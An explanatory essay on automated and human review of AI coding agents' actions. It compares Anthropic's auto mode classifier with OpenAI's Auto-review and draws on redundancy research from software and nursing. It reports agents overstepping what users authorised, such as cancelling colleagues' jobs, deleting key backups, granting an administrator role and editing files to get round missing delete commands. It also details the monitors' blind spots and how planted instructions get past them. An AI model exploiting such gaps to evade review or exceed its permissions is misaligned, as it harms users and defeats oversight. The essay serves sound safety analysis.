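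*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether telling reviewers what to look for helps them catch flaws. The 150 participants reviewed new code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote private data into a log when the database returned an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly. Some reviewers were told nothing about security. The others were asked to look for security problems, and some of these also got a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or one with seven questions chosen to suit this code. The percentages here are calculated from the published counts.

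| What reviewers received | Found private data in the log | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Request only | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Request and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Request and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The request made a very large difference. The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even though both included questions about the two flaws. The groups were small enough to hide a modest benefit, but the reviewers' explanations suggest why a large one did not appear. The checklist's question did not help one reviewer, who wrote afterwards, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable".

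The one person who found the private data without prompting worked at a bank that sent warning emails about this exact mistake. This is a single case, but like the other results, it suggests that knowing about a specific past failure helps more than knowing that failures are possible.

These experiments are not enough to conclude that adding a line saying "check this for danger" would fix permission prompts, which already exist to make users consider whether a command is safe. Each reviewer read only one change, so the experiments didn't test whether a request to look for danger still works the hundredth time someone reads it. Both experiments also gave every reviewer flawed code, so they could not measure how many sound changes a more suspicious reviewer would reject.

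### Asking only about critical actions

If too many harmless prompts wear people out, the agent could ask less often. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) proposes that an agent ask permission only for *critical* (potentially harmful) actions, so that the human can do other work in between. A separate model would measure how critical each action is.

The paper describes this as a way to save the human's time, on the assumption that having a person monitor every action "guarantees maximal safety" but is inefficient. Anthropic's results contradict the safety claim, since people who see every command may approve most of the dangerous ones. Asking less often could therefore make the user safer as well as save them time.

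Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A filter flags nine of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones, so the user sees 209 prompts instead of 10,000. About one prompt in 23 is now harmful, compared with one in 1,000 before. Harmful prompts are still rarer than in the laboratory experiments, but the user has more time to read each one.

The combined catch rate is

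share of harmful actions that the filter flags × share of those that the user rejects.

If the filter flags 90% of hidden harmful steps and the user rejects half of those, together they catch 45%, more than three times the testers' rate. But the user never sees the harmful steps that the filter misses, so the combined rate can't exceed the filter's own. If the filter flags only 10%, even a user who rejects every flagged step will catch no more than 10%.

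The proposal's main weakness in catching hidden harmful steps is that choosing which actions are critical already requires recognizing the danger. A filter that doesn't detect the danger of microwaving an egg will classify the step as cooking, and no one will ask the user about it.

Fixed rules avoid part of this problem. An agent could ask the user before every deletion, payment or change of permissions, without anyone having to predict whether that action would do harm. Such a rule would have made the agent ask about the administrator role. But it would not have covered the napkins, because putting napkins on a counter doesn't fall into any dangerous category. An action's category can also be hard to recognize, as when a standard build command deletes source code. Broader rules would cover more of these cases, but they would bring back the long series of prompts about harmless actions.

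*The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* also discusses using the human's answers to make the agent smarter. This needs caution if people approve most dangerous commands. An agent that learned from the testers in Anthropic's study would have received 910 approvals of dangerous commands and 143 rejections.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if the user knows such a change is coming, but the agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task, so its user would have had little reason to start watching.

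## How often do automated reviewers catch one in real use?

An automated reviewer does not get tired, and it can check every command, even in routine tasks where nobody expects trouble. Anthropic offers one called *auto mode* in Claude Code, and OpenAI offers one called *Auto-review* in its coding agent, Codex. Both replace the user in answering permission prompts.

### How auto mode reviews an action

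When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it divided the agent's actions into three groups:

- Actions that only read or search run without review, as do actions that the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode ignores advance permissions so broad that the agent could use them to run any code.
- Edits to files in the project folder also run without review. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
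- Everything else goes to the *classifier*, a language model that allows or blocks the action. This group includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Actions the filter allows go ahead. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

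The slower stage can release an action the filter flagged, but it can't catch one the filter missed. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. It released about 95% of the ordinary actions the filter had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

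The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could mislead the classifier, for example if the agent wrote that the user had already approved a deletion. It removes the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with the explanations and results left in, and it did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Under the final design, if an agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

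### How Auto-review differs

Auto-review depends on a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes what happens when the agent needs more than this:

1. The agent asks to do something outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website or editing a file in another folder.
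2. A separate reviewing agent reads the request and a shortened record of the session.
3. The reviewing agent approves or denies the request and gives a reason.
4. If it approves, the action runs. If not, Codex must find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer sees the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands, though not its hidden reasoning, so it could check where the name "abc123" came from. But it also reads the agent's account of the task, which may sound confident but be wrong. Anthropic's tests suggest it is better to leave that account out, but they covered only its own classifier, which has different instructions.

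*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Agents took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, without review. Auto-review denied seven of the remaining 720 and approved the other 713.

A hidden harmful step could easily be among the 9,280. A build command can delete the project's source code without leaving the project folder, so Codex could run it without approval. Wu and colleagues tested approval systems on commands like this, but they left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harmful actions in their tests would never have reached its reviewer.

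### The companies' own scores

| Test | Dangerous actions | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager cases | 90.3% | 0.9% of real requests |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89% | Not given |

These figures can't show which system is better. With only 52 dangerous actions, a 17% miss rate means about nine misses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode's true catch rate on such actions could be from 70% to 91%, which includes both other scores.

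The cases also differ in difficulty. In August, Anthropic used commands it had chosen as clearly dangerous. Human testers caught 13.6% of those same commands. OpenAI's cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's real traffic contained too few dangerous ones, and they do not say how many they made.

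None of these tests used a representative sample of hidden harmful steps. Anthropic took its 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A harmful step could not be in the set if it looked useful to everyone and nobody traced the damage back to it. OpenAI's test of its code reviewer had the same gap because it contained only known bugs.

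The false alarm rates also measure different things. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests that Auto-review denied after users had approved them. Since people approve most dangerous commands, some of those denials may have been correct. Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 actions include those that skip the classifier. If they do, the comparable OpenAI figure is 0.07%, the share of all actions that Auto-review denied.

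In one outside test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran both products through the same 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% on average succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the planners explain most of the difference. Auto-review still helped substantially, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The test did not cover honest mistakes.

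Giving the reviewer more facts helped in another outside test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against auto mode, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

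Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and used a language model to grade the harm in each. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems, where the same mistake does more damage.

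The products have also changed since these tests. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. The classifier now usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. The documentation gives no catch rate for this version.

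### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code). The agent could do this with a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, even though the user did not mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as general permission.

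As with the request to clean up old branches, the missing fact was what the user wanted, which the user could have supplied in a few seconds. This is a reason for the agent to ask before taking a clearly destructive action when the evidence of consent is indirect, even if it asks about little else.

The finding doesn't show that misjudged consent is the main cause of misses in general, because there were only about nine misses to examine and the test set left out actions whose danger nobody had noticed.

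Anthropic wrote in March that it had tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits. Under the current documentation, however, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because the user hasn't named the branch. An approval normally covers only one action.

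A user can also set limits, such as "don't push", which normally hold until the user withdraws them. The classifier rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear if Claude Code drops the message containing it when shortening a long conversation. A fixed rule in the settings does not have this weakness.

### A test of ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose limits were easy to overstep. The 128 requests covered four kinds of routine work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where colleagues had jobs with similar names. A fixed rule determined which items each request authorised.

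Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus judged whether each action stayed within the rule. A person rechecked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorised actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |

The miss rate was 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), and the false alarm rate was 19.8%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. Most of that gain came from service restarts, where the share rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

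Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reached the classifier. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files in the project folder, and all 51 of the unauthorised edits went through. The simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual delete command, it edited the list directly. Many real systems don't work this way, but some companies control their servers through files in a project.

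Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%), so file edits don't explain most of the gap. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it reviewed.

A more important reason is probably that the permitted and forbidden items were so alike. The agent might have read a list showing that a job belonged to a colleague, but the classifier is not given the results of commands, only a job name much like the one the user mentioned. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on how many items a command affects. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target, and 77.6% when the wording was broadest. They call this comparison exploratory because the mix of tasks also differed between the groups.

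The two tests also counted different things. Cancelling a colleague's test job is unauthorised but may be only a nuisance, whereas someone had thought each of Anthropic's 52 actions worth refusing or recording. Ji and colleagues say their miss rate is not comparable with the 17%. Their result still suggests that auto mode would catch fewer than 83% of the agent's oversteps in a team whose members own similarly named resources.

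Wu and colleagues found that the classifier can examine a script the agent wrote during the session, but not the contents of a program already in the project. Among their tasks that hid a destructive program behind an ordinary command, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval at all. They ran the classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

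Showing a reviewer the full conversation worked less well than showing it what the command did. When Wu and colleagues gave their own reviewing model the full conversation instead of just the command, harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6% of dangerous tasks, but the share of safe tasks it blocked rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. When they gave it only the command and a record of what the command had done when run on a copy, harm occurred in 1.0% of dangerous tasks and the model blocked no safe tasks.

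Adding the full dialogue to that record raised harm from 1.0% to 7.8%. The reviewer may have mistaken something in the dialogue for consent, as Anthropic's classifier did. But no user in these tasks wanted the destructive effect, so a reviewer could ignore users' wishes without blocking a destructive effect they wanted. In real work, such a reviewer would block deletions that users ask for.

### Why most flags are false alarms

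A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but harmful actions may be rarer still. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that Anthropic's March rates apply. In 100,000 actions, 100 would be harmful:

| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 7 | 8,492 | 1 in 92 |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | 400 | About 1 in 6 |

The slower stage would remove about 8,100 false alarms but add ten misses. That trade-off is reasonable if false alarms annoy users into turning the reviewer off, but bad if any of the ten additional missed actions deletes a live database.

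The rate of one harmful action in 1,000 is an assumption. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, about one flag in 49 would be right. The miss rate is also very uncertain, but it has much less effect on the share of flags that are right. In the original example, that share would be about 19% if the classifier missed 9% of harmful actions and about 15% if it missed 30%. But the number of harmful actions that got through would rise from 9 to 30.

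At the measured 17% miss rate, an agent that took 200 such actions a day would get a harmful one past the classifier about once a month, compared with about once every five days without a reviewer.

Counting blocks is therefore a poor way to judge a reviewer. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful there. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure would be much the same even if its agents had never attempted anything dangerous.

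### What happens after a block

A block protects the user only if the agent then does something safer. Both companies' systems return the refusal to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer method, not a way around the block. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received. In their snapshot, it did so after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

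A revised action can also give the reviewer a fact it lacked. Auto mode now blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if it refers to the folder only through a variable whose value the classifier can't see. According to Anthropic, Claude can then repeat the command with the actual path written out, and the classifier can judge what the command would delete.

An agent doesn't always change course after a warning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested existing reviewers on tasks with planted instructions. The reviewers detected 58.57% of the attacks on average. Even when they detected the risk, fewer than 37.26% of the attacks were stopped, and the agent did what the user wanted in less than 2.31% of cases.

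They trained a reviewer that can answer "update" as well as "proceed" or "refuse". When it answers "update", it explains what is wrong with the plan, the agent rewrites it, and the reviewer checks the new version. In one test, the agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the attacks were instructions hidden in tool results. With an older reviewer in the same loop, the agent completed 13.21% of the users' tasks, and 4.00% of the attacks succeeded. With the new reviewer, the agent completed 81.25% of the tasks, and 6.08% of the attacks succeeded.

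Asking for a revision therefore preserved far more useful work than refusing, with a small loss of safety. But planted instructions are easier to fix than honest mistakes, because the reviewer can tell the agent to ignore them and return to the original request. After an honest mistake, there may be nothing to remove, and the reviewer would have to know a better way to do the task, such as which cloud role lets someone read the bills and do nothing else.

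Retrying also gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If an agent tried three versions of a harmful action, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through. The true chance is probably lower, because a classifier that catches one version is likely to catch similar ones.

Both systems limit such attempts. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI interrupts Codex after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. When no user was present, auto mode originally ended the run at its limit. Anthropic has since changed this, and now the action is still blocked but Claude keeps working. This makes long jobs less likely to fail because of a false alarm, but it also means that an agent that keeps trying harmful actions is no longer forced to stop.

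Someone who gets a prompt after several blocks has more reason to look closely than someone answering their hundredth routine prompt. However, if only one flag in six is right, most of the blocked actions people check will be harmless, and people may get used to overruling the reviewer. OpenAI makes it harder to overrule the reviewer by accident. A user can approve only the exact action that Auto-review denied, for one retry, and the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

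### Limiting the damage from a miss

A sandbox can prevent harm that no reviewer recognises. An agent without network access can't upload a file of passwords, however harmless the command looks. When users combine Claude Code's sandbox with auto mode, commands have no network access by default, and the agent has to list the sites that a command needs. If the classifier approves the list, Claude Code opens those sites for that command only.

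The sandbox still has to let the agent do its job. An agent that edits a project must be able to change the project's files, so it can also damage them. An agent that sets up cloud permissions needs a credential that lets it grant them.

Version control lets the user undo many of these mistakes by restoring an earlier version, but it doesn't help with work the user hasn't yet saved to it. Claude Code now checks for such work before running a command that could discard it, and shows the classifier what it finds. Some files, such as those containing passwords and keys, should never be in version control. When the agents in Qu and colleagues' study deleted the only backup of a live service's keys, there would probably have been no earlier version to restore.

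Wu and colleagues tested how well an agent undoes harmful changes when the decision is left to it. Their system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of the files it has changed after each command and lets it reverse the changes. On the 102 tasks with destructive programs, the agent reversed something in 66, and only three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm because the agent either didn't notice the damage or didn't act on it.

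Some effects can't be undone. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a credential once an agent has sent it. The owner can cancel and replace it, but someone may already have used it. On Wu and colleagues' other set of tasks, which included leaks, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no protection. The difference is small enough to be chance, but YoloFS clearly did not help.

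Making actions reversible can prevent as much lasting damage as improving the reviewer. If users could undo two thirds of the 17 misses in the earlier example, about six would do lasting damage, the same number as if the reviewer caught 94% and nothing could be undone. But someone has to notice the problem in time. Railway lets customers restore a deleted volume for 48 hours, which helps only if they notice the deletion within that time. An account owner can withdraw an administrator role in a minute, but may have no reason to check who holds it if the bills arrive as expected.

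## How much does a second reviewer add to the first?

Damage can be undone only if someone notices it, which is a reason to add a second reviewer and stop more of the harm beforehand. People usually argue for this by multiplying miss rates. If each reviewer misses 10% of harmful steps, only 1% should get past two reviewers and 0.1% past three.

John Wentworth wrote that using one AI system to oversee another is a brittle way to stay safe. Someone replied that a system with a failure detector breaks down only when the main part fails and the detector misses the failure, so the two probabilities multiply and even an unreliable detector helps.

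Written out in full, the multiplication is always correct:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful steps, 1% get past both only if their misses are *independent*, meaning the second reviewer also misses 10% of the steps that got past the first. But those steps aren't a typical sample of harmful steps. If the second reviewer misses 70% of them, 7% of all harmful steps get past both. Tests of reviewers usually report only the miss rate for harmful steps in general, which isn't enough to calculate how many would get past both reviewers.

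Wentworth's own objection was that people use an AI reviewer because they can't see the problem themselves, so nobody is left to notice if the reviewer misses it. He expects plans of this kind to go wrong in ways that nobody thought to list. He contrasts them with the codes that protect stored data, where a mature theory specifies which errors a code will detect. He adds that an extra safeguard is sure to help only if it can't cause failures of its own. Several people replied that an imperfect check is still better than none, which is often true but leaves open how much better off the user is.

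### Some steps are hard for every reviewer

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how far the simple multiplication can go wrong. They were studying systems in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. Their reasoning carries over to reviewers as follows:

1. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a reviewer, picked at random from some group, misses the harmful step *x*.
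2. The average miss rate is the mean of θ over all harmful steps, E[θ].
3. Two reviewers from the group who work separately both miss *x* with probability θ(*x*)².
4. Averaged over all harmful steps, the probability that both miss is E[θ²].
5. The variance of θ is, by definition, E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore

P(both miss) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result of simple multiplication. The variance is never negative, so the true figure is at least as high as that result, and equals it only if every harmful step is equally hard to catch. If some steps are harder to catch than others, reviewers' misses will be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to or copy each other.

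If 90% of harmful steps are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, each would miss 10% overall (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%). The variance in the miss rate across steps is 0.0576, so both reviewers would miss about 6.8% of harmful steps (10% squared, or 1%, plus 5.76%). Hard steps make up 82% of those the first reviewer misses, and the second reviewer would probably miss them too.

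Adding more reviewers of the same kind lowers the miss rate slowly. Three would miss 5.5% of harmful steps, and it would take twelve to get below the 1% calculated for two by multiplying their miss rates. If each of the twelve also rejected 5% of harmless steps, independently of the others, together they would reject 46% of them.

In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood finds the same pattern outside software, in a model of redundant hardware where a part's chance of failing varies with its operating conditions.

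How the reviewers' verdicts are combined also matters. This table uses the same easy and hard steps, and assumes that each reviewer rejects 5% of harmless steps independently:

| Arrangement | Harmful steps missed | Harmless steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Two reviewers, both must reject | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 9.3% | 0.7% |

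A majority vote removes most of the false alarms but hardly any of the misses, because on a hard step the majority is usually wrong. If a step is blocked only when both reviewers reject it, more harmful steps get through than with one reviewer. Auto mode uses this rule, blocking an action only if its fast filter and its slower stage both reject it. To catch more harmful steps, a second reviewer therefore has to see the steps that the first one approved and be able to block them.

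### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it with one another. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases.

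Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 cases. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

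About half of the faults affected two or more versions. These shared faults came from mistakes that different people naturally make. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in geometry but can fail on a computer because computers round numbers.

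Differences in the programmers' backgrounds did little to prevent this. The students had degrees in subjects from astronomy to management science, and the shared faults found in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. The group's most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Advocates of the technique disputed the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and other problems might give different results, according to the original paper.

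Groups of three versions voting by majority were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, according to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) in *Modelling software design diversity*. The improvement is much larger than in the example with easy and hard steps, because few cases in the experiment caused a majority of the programmers to fail. Some groups of three were less reliable than the best single versions, though. Littlewood and colleagues also cite a 1985 experiment in which a backup version prevented about 70% of the failures that the main version would have had alone. A fully independent backup that rarely failed would have prevented nearly all of them.

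These results suggest that a second reviewer might catch most of what the first one missed or very little of it, even if the two work separately. They don't establish a typical figure.

### A reviewer who finds different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same group. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. For reviewers of two kinds, A and B, each with its own difficulty function, the result is

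P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the steps that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when each reviewer is especially good at catching the steps the other tends to miss. Two such reviewers catch more together than they would if their misses were independent.

The next table uses the earlier figures for both reviewers. For each reviewer, 10% of harmful steps are hard, and it misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Only the overlap between their hard steps changes.

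| Share of harmful steps that are hard for both | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same hard steps) | 6.8% |
| 5% | 3.6% |
| 1% (the overlap that chance would give) | 1.0% |
| 0% (no hard steps in common) | 0.4% |

All the reviewers in this table would get the same score in an ordinary test, so choosing the second reviewer by catch rate alone could lead to any of these results.

A worse reviewer can be the better second reviewer if its misses are unrelated to how hard a step was for the first. A second copy of the first reviewer, which misses 10% of harmful steps, would bring the joint miss rate down to 6.8%. A reviewer that missed 40% of harmful steps, but whose misses were unrelated in this way, would bring it down to 4%. It would lose this advantage if it missed more than about 68% of harmful steps. Littlewood and colleagues describe this danger in general terms when they warn against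 picking a method just because it is different.

A fair comparison must also hold the false alarm rate constant. A second reviewer who rejected half of all steps at random would be independent of the first and would cut the joint miss rate to 5%, but would also reject half the useful work.

Negative covariance may be rare in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from two sets of experimental data and found it positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for another experiment. Littlewood and colleagues call that other experiment rather contrived, and they see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Different methods can still be worth using, because they can reduce the covariance even if it stays positive.

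Keeping reviewers apart can make some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used separately written software in the flight controls of the A320. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, barring an agent's second reviewer from talking to the user prevents a careless remark from swaying the review, but it also stops the reviewer from asking which branches the user meant to delete.

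### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic published enough data from its test of 1,053 dangerous commands to calculate how much the misses of the human testers and its automated classifier overlapped. It reports the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped. The other cells in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
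|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have been 943 out of 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. That gain of just over half a percentage point would have required the testers to answer all the prompts for harmless commands as well.

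Correlated misses explain only part of this result. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. The larger problem is the testers' low catch rate overall. A person who rejected half of those 116 commands would have raised the combined catch rate to 94.5%.

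If the human testers are treated as the first reviewer, the same counts show that adding the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 89.6%. A team that still approves every command by hand would therefore gain a lot from an automated reviewer, but a team that already has one would gain almost nothing from also having a person click through prompts.

The 5% figure (six out of 116) has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11% if the misses are independent, but the true interval could be much wider if many of them involve the same command. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used nine equally often, each would have appeared 117 times, so a single command that the classifier nearly always allowed could account for all 116 of its misses. The 5% would then describe how people respond to that one command.

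The testers' misses were also counted under conditions that favour independence between the two reviewers, because the testers were answering ordinary permission prompts rather than reviewing commands that a classifier had already cleared. In real use, a person who knows that an automated check has approved a command has less reason to study it.

Harmful commands would also be rarer for the second reviewer. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 89% of those, about one in 9,000 of the commands it lets through is harmful. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rarer, so a good first reviewer can make the second one worse. No formula based on the reviewers' separate scores includes this effect, because the second reviewer's miss rate changes once the first is in place.

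### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have long used second reviewers. Before giving a patient a high-risk drug, a nurse often has to have another nurse check the drug, the dose and the patient's identity. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence that this prevents mistakes and found 13 studies, three of which they rated as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studied whether double-checking changed how often patients were harmed.

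The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that the review shows a shortage of good studies and that hospitals should keep using double checks judiciously. This is a fair reading of the review, because a lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none, particularly when nurses in the studies did between 52% and 97% of the required checks.

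One older study did find a benefit. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. This 29% reduction is far below the 90% that the simple multiplication would predict for a second nurse who missed one error in ten. The researchers questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

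The quality of the second check may explain much of this. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2020), most nurses followed the rule to double-check but rarely did so independently. Primed checks were very common and had no benefit over a single check in the number or severity of errors, according to the conclusions reprinted in IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*.

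Priming adds to the correlation that comes from hard cases. If the second reviewer accepts the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judges the step afresh, the joint miss rate in the earlier example rises from 6.8% to 8.4%, compared with 10% for a single reviewer. A second reviewer who always accepts the first verdict adds nothing, although the records will show that two people approved the step. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten these checks, likewise notes that a check documented in hospital records may not have been independent.

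Each double-check in the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If the older study's error reduction applied there, the hospital would spend around 120 hours on double-checks for each error it prevented. That could be worthwhile for a drug where a mistake can kill, but could be hard to justify for all drugs, especially since tired nurses make mistakes too.

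Even when nurses carry out a double-check, it may not cover the mistake. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes mock emergencies in which hospital staff treated a simulated child. In 29 cases, a double-check could have stopped an error in ordering or preparing a drug, but all 29 errors reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the step containing the error but did not notice it. In the other 15, the error apparently reached the patient because the nurses' check did not include that step.

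These failures need different remedies. A checklist might have made the nurses cover the steps they skipped, but would not have helped the pairs who checked the right step and missed the error. Those pairs might have done better if the second nurse had calculated the dose from scratch. Similarly, the second reviewer of a cloud plan would write down which role someone needs to read the bills, and only then see the role the agent picked. An engineer who had just written "billing viewer" would be unlikely to overlook an administrator role.

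People may also feel less responsible for a check when they share it. The article on oncology nurses lists this among the known objections to double-checking, along with the extra workload and the need for full attention. Each nurse may take less care because the other is there and so miss more than they would alone, which would reduce the benefit of having a second reviewer.

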